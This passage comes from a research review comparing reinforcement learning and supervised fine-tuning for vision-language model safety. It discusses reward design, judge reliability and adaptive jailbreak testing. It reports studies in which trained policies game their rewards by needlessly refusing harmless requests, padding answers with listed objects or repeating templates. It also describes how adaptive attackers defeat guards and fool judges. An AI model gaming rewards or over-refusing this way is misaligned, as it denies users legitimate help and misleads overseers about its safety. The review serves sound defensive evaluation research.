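$$|\Delta_{\mathrm{safety}}| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(p^{*}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

This bound can be too loose to help. Suppose there are two paths, and training raises the probability of one from 1% to 50%. The bound is then about 4.9, but a safety rate can never change by more than 1.

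Their experiments are also consistent with the sceptics' explanation. The 32-billion-parameter SFT and reinforcement-learning models started from the same base model but were trained on different data, and the reinforcement-learning runs used early stopping.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning the same starting model, prompts, labels and computing budget. Training both for the same number of epochs doesn't guarantee equal compute, because reinforcement learning also has to generate the answers it learns from. The test would also report harmful compliance and over-refusal separately.

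| Comparison | Same starting model | Same training data | Both error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, PPO and SFT | Yes | Same labelled images, but SFT used a template | Yes |
| Piao and colleagues, one rulebook at a time | Yes | Apparently | No, mostly F1 |
| Piao and colleagues, GRPO and QwenGuard | Unclear | Yes | No, mostly F1 |
| Cho and colleagues, 32B models | Yes | No | No, harmful prompts only |
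| SecTOW and plain SFT | Yes | No | Yes |
| SafeGRPO and VLGuard fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes |

F1 is a poor substitute for the two error rates. Under L5, where 59% of the images are unsafe, a guard that flags everything has a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 74.2. The guard trained by GRPO on L5 itself scored only 72.9. GLM-4V-9B, an untrained model in the same tests, scored 73.4 under L5 and 0 under L1, which is consistent with flagging nearly every image.

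None of these comparisons fully meets the standard. Qu and colleagues come closest, and their results favour SFT on the training task and PPO on unfamiliar images and general ability. But they tested whether a VLM could recognise unsafe pictures, not whether it could resist jailbreaks. The SecTOW and SafeGRPO comparisons do test jailbreaks, but they compare models trained on different data.

A better experiment would train three copies of one VLM on the same harmful and harmless prompts: one by SFT on written answers, one by SFT on the model's own answers that pass a reward check, and one by GRPO with the same check. If the second copy did as well as the third, developers could get the benefit of learning from a model's own outputs without reinforcement learning.

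## Whether the rewards and test scores measure safety

Even a perfectly matched comparison of SFT and GRPO depends on the check that decides which answers are good. Developers use such checks both to reward the policy during training and to score the finished model. If a check labels some harmful answers as safe, training can make the policy write more of them, and a test with the same flaw will not reveal the increase.

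### The errors each reward invites

| Reward source | Example | What earns reward | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | SecTOW's defender | A listed phrase where the label calls for refusal | Rewards the phrase even if harmful help follows |
| Label matches | SafeGRPO's verdicts | A stated verdict that equals the prepared label | Repeats mistakes in the labels and ignores the model's reasons |
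| A judge's verdict | BlueSuffix | An answer that the judge considers harmless | Rewards harmful answers that the judge misreads |
| A learned cost | Safe RLHF-V | A low predicted harm score | Rewards answers whose harm the cost model underestimates |

A policy can't change a prepared label by rewording its answer, so it can't exploit this reward through wording, although wrong labels still train it to give wrong answers. The other three rewards depend on the answer's wording, and a policy that samples thousands of answers is likely to produce some that score higher than they should. A judge or cost model is harder to exploit than a list of phrases, but its mistakes are harder for a developer to predict.

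The list that Rong and colleagues use in SafeGRPO includes "sorry", "cannot", "unsafe" and "not allowed". Suppose a developer uses this list to train a model that should keep the endings of novels secret but answer questions about household safety. Here are three invented answers:

| Answer | Wanted behaviour | What the list detects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry to spoil it, but the gardener did it." | Refuse | A refusal | 1 |
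| "That would ruin the last chapter for you." | Refuse | No refusal | 0 |
| "The ladder looks unsafe. Move it to level ground." | Answer | A refusal | 0 |

If the first two answers were in the same GRPO group, the update would make the spoiler more likely and the tactful refusal less likely. Training on the third row would make the model less likely to warn people about a real danger.

Dai and colleagues defend rules by arguing that they give stable rewards, whereas a reward model's outputs fluctuate. Rules also require little annotation, since SecTOW needs only yes-or-no labels. Stability helps GRPO because identical answers always earn identical rewards, so noise from a judge can't create false differences within a group.

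The defence holds as long as a listed phrase reliably indicates refusal. This is most likely early in training, when the model's refusals still use the stock wording it learned in a supervised cold start. It becomes less likely as training continues, because the model is rewarded for using the phrase rather than for refusing. A developer can easily check this by periodically reading a sample of the rewarded answers.

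### How often policies exploit the reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often VLMs learn to earn reward without behaving well. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, then trained them with GRPO on 649 harmless and risky image-text prompts. A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged their answers to 320 test prompts. Answers counted as reward hacking if, for example, they refused needlessly, ignored the question or were generic. Correct refusals of risky requests did not count.

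They compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward used the risk label and a list of refusal phrases. On risky requests, it gave +3 for refusing and −3 for answering. On harmless ones, it gave −1.5 for refusing and +1.5 for answering.
- The answer-aware reward gave less weight to this score and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also gave points for naming objects from a list prepared for each image, and deducted points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

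The outcome-only reward favours caution. If a request has probability $p$ of being risky, refusing scores $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ on average, and answering scores the negative of that. Refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is above one third, even if the request is probably harmless. All three rewards also deduct 0.01 points per word. With the outcome-only reward, a dismissive ten-word answer to a harmless question scores 0.9 points more than a helpful 100-word answer.

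The table shows the share of answers that the judge classed as reward hacking, in per cent.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The problem got worse when Yao and colleagues added borderline prompts to training and testing. The 2B model's rate with the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1%.

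Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning created many of these failures. In several settings, hacking was more common among answers that received a higher reward than the SFT model's answers than it was among all answers. This shows that the reward favoured bad answers, but it doesn't show how many of these failures the SFT model already had. The judge's direct comparison is more convincing. When the 32B model was trained with the outcome-only reward, the judge scored its answer lower after reinforcement learning than before on 54.9% of the prompts.

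The policies exploited the rewards by refusing harmless requests, naming objects to collect points without using what the image showed, or repeating a fixed template. To provoke template repetition, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for similar wording and −1 for anything else, whatever the request. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group.

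The paper suggests that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, which makes sense because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. But DAPO, a variant of GRPO, did about as badly as RLOO on the 2B model and slightly better than GRPO on the 8B model, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

#### Which remedies worked

Reference answers reduced hacking at every model size, and larger models hacked less whichever reward was used. The best combination of model size and reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. Dai and colleagues value rules because they take few resources. Reference answers take more, because each prompt needs its own, and Yao and colleagues used a 397-billion-parameter model to write them.

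Checking visual evidence by keyword increased hacking at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. In a separate experiment on charts, a VLM judged whether each answer matched the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks, and in the chart experiment the same VLM rewarded the answers and scored the results.

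These rates are not estimates for SecTOW or SafeGRPO. SecTOW rewards correct refusals and correct answers equally, whereas Yao and colleagues deliberately made the outcome-only reward favour refusals. They also removed prompts in which they detected an attack method, so their study covers ordinary risky questions rather than jailbreaks.

### When every sampled answer is unsafe

Even an accurate reward teaches GRPO nothing when every answer in a group earns the same, a problem that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, call advantage collapse. They studied text-only reasoning models with a yes-or-no safety reward. If the policy answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

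$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of eight answers has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe answers if each is independently safe with probability $p = 0.5$, but only a 34% chance if $p = 0.05$. In preliminary runs, about half of the groups contained only unsafe answers.

A graded reward would restore a training signal in these groups but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because if all eight answers are unsafe, the least harmful ones still get a positive advantage and become more likely.

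#### Unsafe diversification

On difficult prompts, Chen and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers stayed high while their meanings became more varied. They call this unsafe diversification and trace it to the entropy bonus, an optional term in the objective that rewards varied outputs. When all the advantages are zero, only this bonus (with weight $\lambda_H$) and the usual drift penalty (with weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$) affect the policy. The best policy over a set of equally unsafe answers is then

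$$\pi^*(y|q) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|q)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

where $q$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the formula takes square roots. Suppose the reference model gives one unsafe answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The square roots are about 0.95 and 0.32, which become 75% and 25% when scaled to sum to one. The answers are more varied but no safer.

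The theorem assumes that the policy can produce only unsafe answers. If the policy gave a single unsafe answer 99% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time, the same formula would raise the safe answer's probability to about 9%. The entropy bonus could therefore help a policy discover refusals if it can produce them.

#### The proposed fix

Chen and colleagues propose a method called Beacon, which makes four changes to GRPO:

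1. It pairs the best answers in each group with the worst and keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps in advantage.
2. For each harmful prompt, it adds a supervised term that trains the policy to imitate a prepared safe answer. This term still works when all the advantages are zero.
3. It rewards only safety on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless refusal scores poorly.
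4. It adds an extra drift penalty on harmless prompts only.

The table shows average error, in per cent. This is the mean of the harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks and the refusal rate on harmless prompts from XSTest. ThinkSafe is the supervised method that supplied Beacon's safe answers.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.57 | 39.10 |
| GRPO | 15.52 | 16.12 |
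| ThinkSafe | 4.50 | 19.09 |
| Beacon | 1.88 | 6.27 |

Beacon, which combines ThinkSafe with GRPO, had the lowest error on both models, and average scores on mathematics and science problems did not fall. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe alone achieved 85% of Beacon's improvement, so most of the gain there did not require reinforcement learning. On the DeepSeek model, Beacon clearly beat both ThinkSafe and GRPO.

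Three other methods for addressing advantage collapse, designed for different tasks, did no better than plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Without the supervised term, Beacon's error on that model rose from 1.88% to 4.68%. Both results support the view that the policy needs an example of a safe answer as well as a non-zero signal. The supervised term also made the model refuse more harmless prompts when these were not treated separately (14.4%, compared with 1.2% for the full method).

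#### Whether this applies to vision-language models

Advantage collapse should also occur in VLMs, because advantages are calculated only from the rewards. It could be more common there. If a VLM misses how a picture changes a question's meaning, it may make the same mistake in all eight answers.

Unsafe diversification is less certain to carry over because the theorem relies on an entropy bonus, which Rong and colleagues disabled in SafeGRPO. Without the bonus, $\alpha$ equals 1 and the formula predicts no spreading. Researchers would need to test both effects by training a VLM with and without the bonus on prompts that combine image and text. They could track how many groups are entirely unsafe and how varied the unsafe answers become.

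### A guard's own share of the refusals

Test scores have a different problem when a guard model screens requests to a VLM. Either model may refuse, but published results usually combine their refusals and credit the total to the guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. When the guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the VLM never receives the request, so every refusal has one source:

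$$\text{guard's share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks}+\text{model refusals}}$$

In one test, the text-only guard WildGuard screened 100 harmful requests to the VLM InternVL3-8B that were disguised as coding tasks. WildGuard blocked 28 and the VLM refused 34 of the others, so the guard's share of the 62 stopped requests was 45%. When Zhang and colleagues gave WildGuard the undisguised requests, which a real defender would not have, it blocked 98 and its share rose to 99%. When the harmful text was in an image, WildGuard could not read it and its share was zero.

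The share identifies which component refused but doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the VLM without the guard. The disguised attacks succeeded 57% of the time without WildGuard and 48% with it. The 28 blocks prevented only about nine successful attacks, and most of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. When WildGuard was given the undisguised requests, the success rate fell to 1%, which greatly exaggerates the protection a user would get.

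Zhang and colleagues also tested GuardReasoner-VL, the guard trained with GRPO, on harmful requests written plainly in images. When it was paired with InternVL3-8B, all 100 responses were refusals, compared with 91 for a text-only guard. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, whereas all 91 refusals in the text-only setup came from InternVL3-8B itself. Total refusals therefore understate the difference between the two guards.

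The difference was much clearer on Pixtral-12B, a VLM that often complies with such requests. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. This is good evidence that GuardReasoner-VL can stop plain requests in images. It also shows why researchers should test guards with a VLM that often complies with harmful requests without one.

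Over-refusal can also inflate a guarded system's safety score. On Gemini models, the configuration with the lowest attack success rate in the study refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

### How well judges agree with people

Attack success rates also depend heavily on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful answers but flagged some harmless ones. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

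If 50 of 100 answers were harmful, those figures imply that the classifier would flag about 50 × 0.974/0.835 ≈ 58 of the 100, and the chat model with the lowest recall would flag three or four. The measured attack success rate would be 58% or less than 4%, depending on which one judged the answers, when the true rate is 50%.

Other judges err in the opposite direction from that chat model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified labels and found that judges substantially overstated the success of adversarial attacks and, on average, did only slightly better than chance. Because judges err in both directions, no single adjustment can correct published scores. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on the same models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers, so it reports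 its results under several judges.

Some of the disagreement comes from answers that are hard to classify. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, many of them chosen because automated judges disagreed on them. After resolving their own disagreements, the two people rated only 132 answers as clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those (78%), and would probably do better on a random sample.

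All of these studies judged text answers. Judges that also interpret images have an additional weakness, because manipulated images can inflate the scores they give, as Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*.

### When similar judges give the reward and the score

A judge's errors matter more if the same judge both rewards the policy in training and scores the test. For example, a hypothetical judge might miss harm near the end of long answers. Before training, 40 of 100 attacks obtain harmful answers, and the judge misses two long ones, so the reported rate is 38%. Training then rewards both refusals and the long harmful answers that the judge misses. If 20 attacks still succeed after training, and 18 of the answers are long ones that the judge misses, the reported rate is 2%. The defence has halved the number of harmful answers,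 but the reported rate has fallen by about 95%.

In Safe RLHF-V, GPT-4o seems to have supplied most of the training preferences and also compared the final answers, so the win rates may partly measure how well the VLM learned GPT-4o's preferences. SafeGRPO uses different models for the two steps, GPT-5 for labels and GPT-4o-mini for test scores, but they come from the same company and may classify similar content as harmful.

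A judge that was not used in training can reveal errors that the training judge missed. This held-out judge should come from a different model family and have different training data, or it may miss the same errors. Chen and colleagues trained Beacon with one reward model and tested it on Qwen3-8B with three judges. The average error was 1.88% with Llama Guard 3, 2.10% with GPT-6 and 1.94% with human annotators, so the improvement does not seem to depend on one judge's mistakes.

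Human labels provide a standard that doesn't depend on any model, but collecting them for every answer is too slow and expensive. They are most useful for answers that the judge passed as safe, because any harmful answers it missed would be among them. These answers should come from the trained model, since training may have changed the kinds of mistakes the model makes. If people checked 300 randomly chosen passed answers and found none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers among all those passed would probably be below about 1%. Annotators can also record partial compliance as a separate category, whereas a yes-or-no judge has to count it as either safe or harmful.

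## How the defences hold up when the attacker adapts

Even a perfect judge can score only the attacks that testers run. Most of the tests described so far use fixed sets of prompts, many of which other researchers wrote before the defence existed. A real attacker can change a refused prompt and try again. An adaptive attacker does this systematically, using the defence's responses or knowledge of its design to choose the next attempt.

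### Four levels of attacker knowledge

| Level | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| No knowledge | Send prompts prepared in advance, without learning from the answers |
| Query access | Send prompts, read the answers and revise the prompts |
| Full knowledge of the defence | Also study its components, instructions and training method, and practise on a copy |
| Access to the weights | Also calculate how a change to the image or text would affect the model's output |

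Each level includes the abilities of the ones before it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides query access into two kinds. Some attackers see only the model's text, while others also see its scores for the possible outputs, which can show that a failed attempt came close. The paper also assumes that attackers know the defence's design and have plenty of computing power. Both assumptions are standard in computer security, and they help ensure that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's lack of resources.

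An attacker's level of access depends on how they reach the model. A customer of a commercial API can query the model, and also knows the defence in full if the developer publishes it. Anyone who downloads a model trained with SafeGRPO has its weights.

### Why a low score on a fixed benchmark sets no upper limit

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if prompt $x$ obtains a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark with one prepared prompt $x_g$ for each of $N$ harmful requests measures

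$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} f(x_g)$$

An adaptive attacker can try a whole set of prompts $X(g)$ for the same request, and needs only one of them to work:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}\ \max_{x\in X(g)} f(x)$$

If an adaptive attacker can choose from a set of prompts that includes the benchmark's own, the attack success rate is at least as high as on the fixed benchmark. It can be 100% even when the fixed rate is zero. A fixed benchmark therefore gives only a lower limit on how often a stronger attacker could succeed.

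A guard that works well against fixed prompts can still fail against an attack that adapts. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Self-Evolving Defense* from a text-only agent, a language model that can use tools. They put the guard model Llama Guard 3 in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tested it with harmful requests from HarmBench. The guard cut the success rate of plain requests from 25.94% to 2.81%, and that of prepared jailbreaks from 25.55% to 8.16%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that revises its prompts after reading the answers, the rate was 98.00% without the guard and 97.92% with it.

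The attacker's skill can matter as much as its knowledge. Dai and colleagues had an untrained attacker rewrite JailBreakV-28k prompts, and 0.84% of its versions succeeded on the undefended Qwen2-VL-7B, compared with 55.09% for SecTOW's fully trained attacker. Even a weak defence would look very strong if it were tested only against the untrained attacker.

### Fifty tries at 3%

SecTOW's final ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 2.98%, which sounds low. Suppose an attacker has a 3% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

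$$1-(1-0.03)^{50} \approx 0.78$$

Real tries are not independent, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. An average of 3% can arise in several ways, each with a different result after 50 tries:

| How an average of 3% per try could arise | Requests that succeed at least once in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 3% of the time | 78% |
| Half the requests succeed 6% of the time, the rest never | 48% |
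| 3% of the requests succeed every time, the rest never | 3% |

A benchmark that makes one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases. An attacker who merely repeats the same prompts can succeed on at most 78% of requests. The figure is lower if some requests are more likely to succeed than others, because more tries are then wasted on requests that never succeed or already have. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating it achieves nothing.

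An adaptive attacker can do better than 78% by using each refusal to work out what to change. The operator can respond, for instance by suspending an account after several flagged requests. Such measures are part of the service, so they don't stop an attacker who can practise on a downloaded copy of the model.

### BlueSuffix's adaptive test

Zhao and colleagues designed BlueSuffix for attackers at the lowest level of knowledge, but they also ran one test against an attacker who knows every component, including the trained suffix generator:

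1. BlueSuffix cleans a jailbreak made with the BAP attack.
2. The attacker applies BAP again, this time to the cleaned image and text.
3. BlueSuffix cleans the new version and adds a suffix, and LLaVA answers.

The average attack success rate across the 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench rose from 4.65% to 5.64%. The rate rose on seven topics, fell on three and stayed the same on three. For illegal activities it rose from 6.19% to 9.28%, which matches 6 and 9 successes in 97 attempts. For hate speech it fell from 7.36% to 6.13%. With counts this small, chance could explain much of the change in either direction.

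The test shows that an attacker gains little by applying the same attack a second time. This is useful to know because the text rewriter sometimes makes a jailbreak stronger, and an attacker could have hoped to build on that.

However, this attacker makes little use of its knowledge. As Zhao and colleagues describe the test, BAP starts from the defence's output, but BlueSuffix then cleans the result again and can undo the new changes. An attacker optimised through the whole defence would judge each candidate by LLaVA's final answer, after the purifier, rewriter and suffix had been applied, and keep only the changes that still worked. Because the image purifier adds random noise, the attacker would have to average over several runs, which takes more computation but is still possible.

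The test also covers only one target model and one attack, and the suffix generator had trained on prompts from that same attack. It doesn't include words drawn in the image. Zhao and colleagues accept that more advanced attacks may get past BlueSuffix, but they call it the strongest available defence against jailbreaks that use both image and text. One adaptive attack on one model is too little evidence for that claim.

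### What the other tests covered

The table compares the safety tests for six of the defences. The last column shows whether the attacks in those tests were adapted to the finished defence.

| Defence | Safety tests | Attacks that respond to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, BlueSuffix | Six attacks on up to four VLMs, plus the adaptive test | Yes, one attack on LLaVA |
| Liu and colleagues, GuardReasoner-VL | 14 sets of labelled prompts and responses | No |
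| Rong and colleagues, SafeGRPO | FigStep, VLGuard, MM-SafetyBench and SIUO | No |
| *SaFeR-VLM* | Six safety benchmarks | Not in these benchmarks |
| Dai and colleagues, SecTOW | MM-SafetyBench, JailBreakV-28k and FigStep | Not in these benchmarks |
| Ma and colleagues, SafeCap | Five safety benchmarks | Not in these benchmarks |

After BlueSuffix, SecTOW comes closest to a test against an adaptive attacker, because its defender faced a changing attacker during training. However, the published success rates for that attacker were measured on the undefended model.

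GuardReasoner-VL's F1 scores are even further from an adaptive test, because an attacker has to get a prompt past the guard and also get the VLM to answer it. A prompt disguised heavily enough to fool the guard may also confuse the VLM, which would help the defence. Measuring how often an attacker manages both requires testing the two models together.

Each method also has a weak point that a well-informed tester would examine first. With SafeGRPO, text in the user's request or image might influence the model's written safety verdicts. With SafeCap, an image might lead the model to write a harmless caption. Standard benchmarks may miss these weaknesses because they are designed for VLMs in general.

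### Evidence from outside attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for text models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a trained attacker on GPT-4o behind each of four defences, without tuning the attacker to any of them. It succeeded on 49% to 64% of MM-SafetyBench requests, depending on the defence.

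Neither study tested any of the six defences in the table. Nasr and colleagues do not describe any of the 12 defences they tested as trained with reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues tested AdaShield, VLMGuard-R1, Llama-Guard-4 and LlavaGuard, all of which act outside the VLM. The results are a strong reason to distrust low scores on fixed benchmarks, but they don't show that SecTOW or SafeGRPO would fail in the same way.

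Training against an attacker that also learns should arguably hold up better. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers, in which training on attacks prepared in advance failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful robustness only when the developer optimised new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack used there.

SecTOW follows this pattern, while SafeGRPO trains on a fixed collection of requests. By this argument, SecTOW should resist new text queries better than a model trained on fixed examples, but it should have little protection against altered images because its attacker can't change the picture. Both predictions need testing, because a language model's inputs are far more varied than the small pixel changes in the classifier studies.

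### A defence that keeps learning

Fixed defences are at a disadvantage because they don't learn from each attempt as the attacker does. Le and colleagues' Self-Evolving Defense (SED) keeps learning after release by storing written security rules, without changing the model's weights. They built it for text agents, and it uses neither images nor reinforcement learning.

SED repeats the following steps:

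1. It searches its library for up to three rules relevant to the new request, and adds them and the more general rules above them to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent carries out the task or refuses.
3. A judge reads the whole record of what the agent did and decides whether it was harmful.
4. If it was, a language model turns the failure into new rules, which state when they apply, what signs to check for and how to respond.
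5. Another step merges each new rule with similar ones, or files it under a more general rule.

The general rules are meant to catch variations that no specific rule covers. In the experiments, the agent and the judge were separate calls to the same model.

#### Results against adaptive attacks

Le and colleagues tested SED with AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two attacks that query the defended agent and revise their prompts within a fixed budget. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, in per cent. The "best alternative" is the best of four other defences in each row.

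| Agent | Attack | No defence | Best alternative | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.00 | 79.70 | 17.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.00 | 35.21 | 7.81 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.31 | 23.12 | 7.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.62 | 10.10 | 8.50 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.38 | 12.19 | 10.43 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.13 | 13.90 | 10.51 |

SED did best in every row, but its lead ranged from less than two percentage points to 62. It helped most on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was the weakest of the three models when none had a defence. On Kimi K3, an existing defence called SafeHarbor did nearly as well.

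Storing rules worked better than storing examples. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showing the agent records of past successful attacks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98.00% to 42.27%. Turning those records into rules cut it to 28.12%, and organising the rules cut it further to 17.82%.

SED also made the remaining jailbreaks take more rounds. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, after a median of 3 rounds. With SED it succeeded on 10, after a median of 11.5 rounds. Many of those successes came early, when the library was still empty.

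#### How much the continued learning adds

Le and colleagues tested how much of SED's protection depends on continued learning. They stopped SED from adding rules to its library after the first 100 requests, while X-Teaming kept attacking GLM-5.2. The cumulative attack success rate was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% when SED kept learning, so the frozen library accounted for about 70% of the reduction.

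This is encouraging for developers who want to test a defence once and then release it. It is weaker evidence for continual learning, because the attack method stayed the same throughout. A harder test would switch to an unfamiliar attack after the library is frozen, which should put it at its greatest disadvantage.

#### Limits and costs

SED learns from successful attacks, so at least one harmful answer usually gets through before it writes a rule. A developer can reduce this problem by filling the library in advance from known attacks. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED may still be less effective against attacks very different from those it has encountered.

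SED also depends on its judge. If the judge misses a harmful answer, no rule is added and the attacker can use the same method again. The judge may also flag a harmless answer, which creates a rule that may block other harmless requests. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent misuse that also includes harmless tasks, some harmless tasks contained steps that looked harmful in isolation, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. The score on harmless tasks was 66.9% without SED, 64.7% with a frozen rule library built from harmful tasks, and 63.1% when SED kept learning. The frozen library also raised needless refusals from 0% to 5.1%.

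An attacker might exploit the way a defence learns. Le and colleagues cite work in which attackers compromised agents that learn from memory by planting experiences, but the adaptive attackers in their own tests only send queries to obtain harmful answers. They don't test an attacker who knows the stored rules or tries to corrupt them.

Extending SED to VLMs would take some work. It finds relevant rules by comparing their text with the text of the request, so it could retrieve the wrong rules when a harmful request is inside an image. Captioning the image might help if the caption mentioned the dangerous detail.

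A developer could keep a reinforcement-learning defence up to date by retraining it on new attacks. BlueSuffix's suffix generator is small, so retraining it should take less compute than retraining a VLM. Another round of SecTOW would change the VLM's weights, so the developer would have to recheck the model's general abilities as well as its safety.

### A sound test protocol

A convincing test would begin by freezing the complete system, including the VLM, any guard, the instructions and all settings. For a defence like SED that learns after release, the tester would freeze the learning procedure and let the rules change. The tester would then do the following:

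1. State the attacker's knowledge, and report a separate result for each level that real users could reach.
2. State the attacker's budget in tries per request and computing time, and report how success grows with the budget.
3. Include attacks on the text, the pixels, words in the image and the combination of image and text. At least one attacker should train or search against the finished defence.
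4. Use one judge to guide the attacker and a different one for the final score, and have people read the apparent successes.
5. Measure over-refusal on the same system with the same settings, including harmless requests that look alarming, such as those in MOSSBench.
6. Run the same attacks on the undefended VLM and on a copy trained with SFT on the same data.

#### The attacker's budget

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret unless we know how many tries the attacker had. Two defences might both have an ASR of 3% after one try, but after 50 tries one could be at 5% and the other at 70%. The first would be far safer for a public service, where an attacker can usually try again.

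Researchers disagree about how large the attacker's budget should be. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Le and colleagues use a fixed budget and count the rounds that each jailbreak takes. Both results matter to an operator, since a defence that a determined expert can break may still stop most casual misuse. Reporting attack success at several budgets would serve both purposes.

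#### The judge and the harmless requests

Repeated tries also multiply a judge's mistakes. Suppose a defence never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 tries is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{50} \approx 0.39$$

The judge's errors alone would make the defence appear to fail on 39% of requests, even if it never did. An attacker that uses the judge's score to improve its prompts can make this worse, because it may learn to fool the judge instead of the defence. A second judge removes some of these false successes, and Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to guard against them.

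Testers should measure over-refusal at the same guard setting as the attack success rate (ASR), because developers can often lower the ASR by making the guard stricter, which may also make it refuse more harmless requests. If the defence learns from attacks, testers should measure over-refusal again after the attacks end, when the defence has accumulated the most rules.

#### Comparisons and human testers

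Comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), would show whether reinforcement learning itself makes a defence harder to break. If both copies resisted the attacks in the fixed benchmarks but only the SFT copy failed against a new attacker, that would be much stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than existing comparisons provide.

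Tests should include human attackers as well as automated ones. In their tests, Nasr and colleagues found that people succeeded where automated search did not, and they recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to do so. If every attempt fails, the result still applies only to the attacks and budgets that the testers used.
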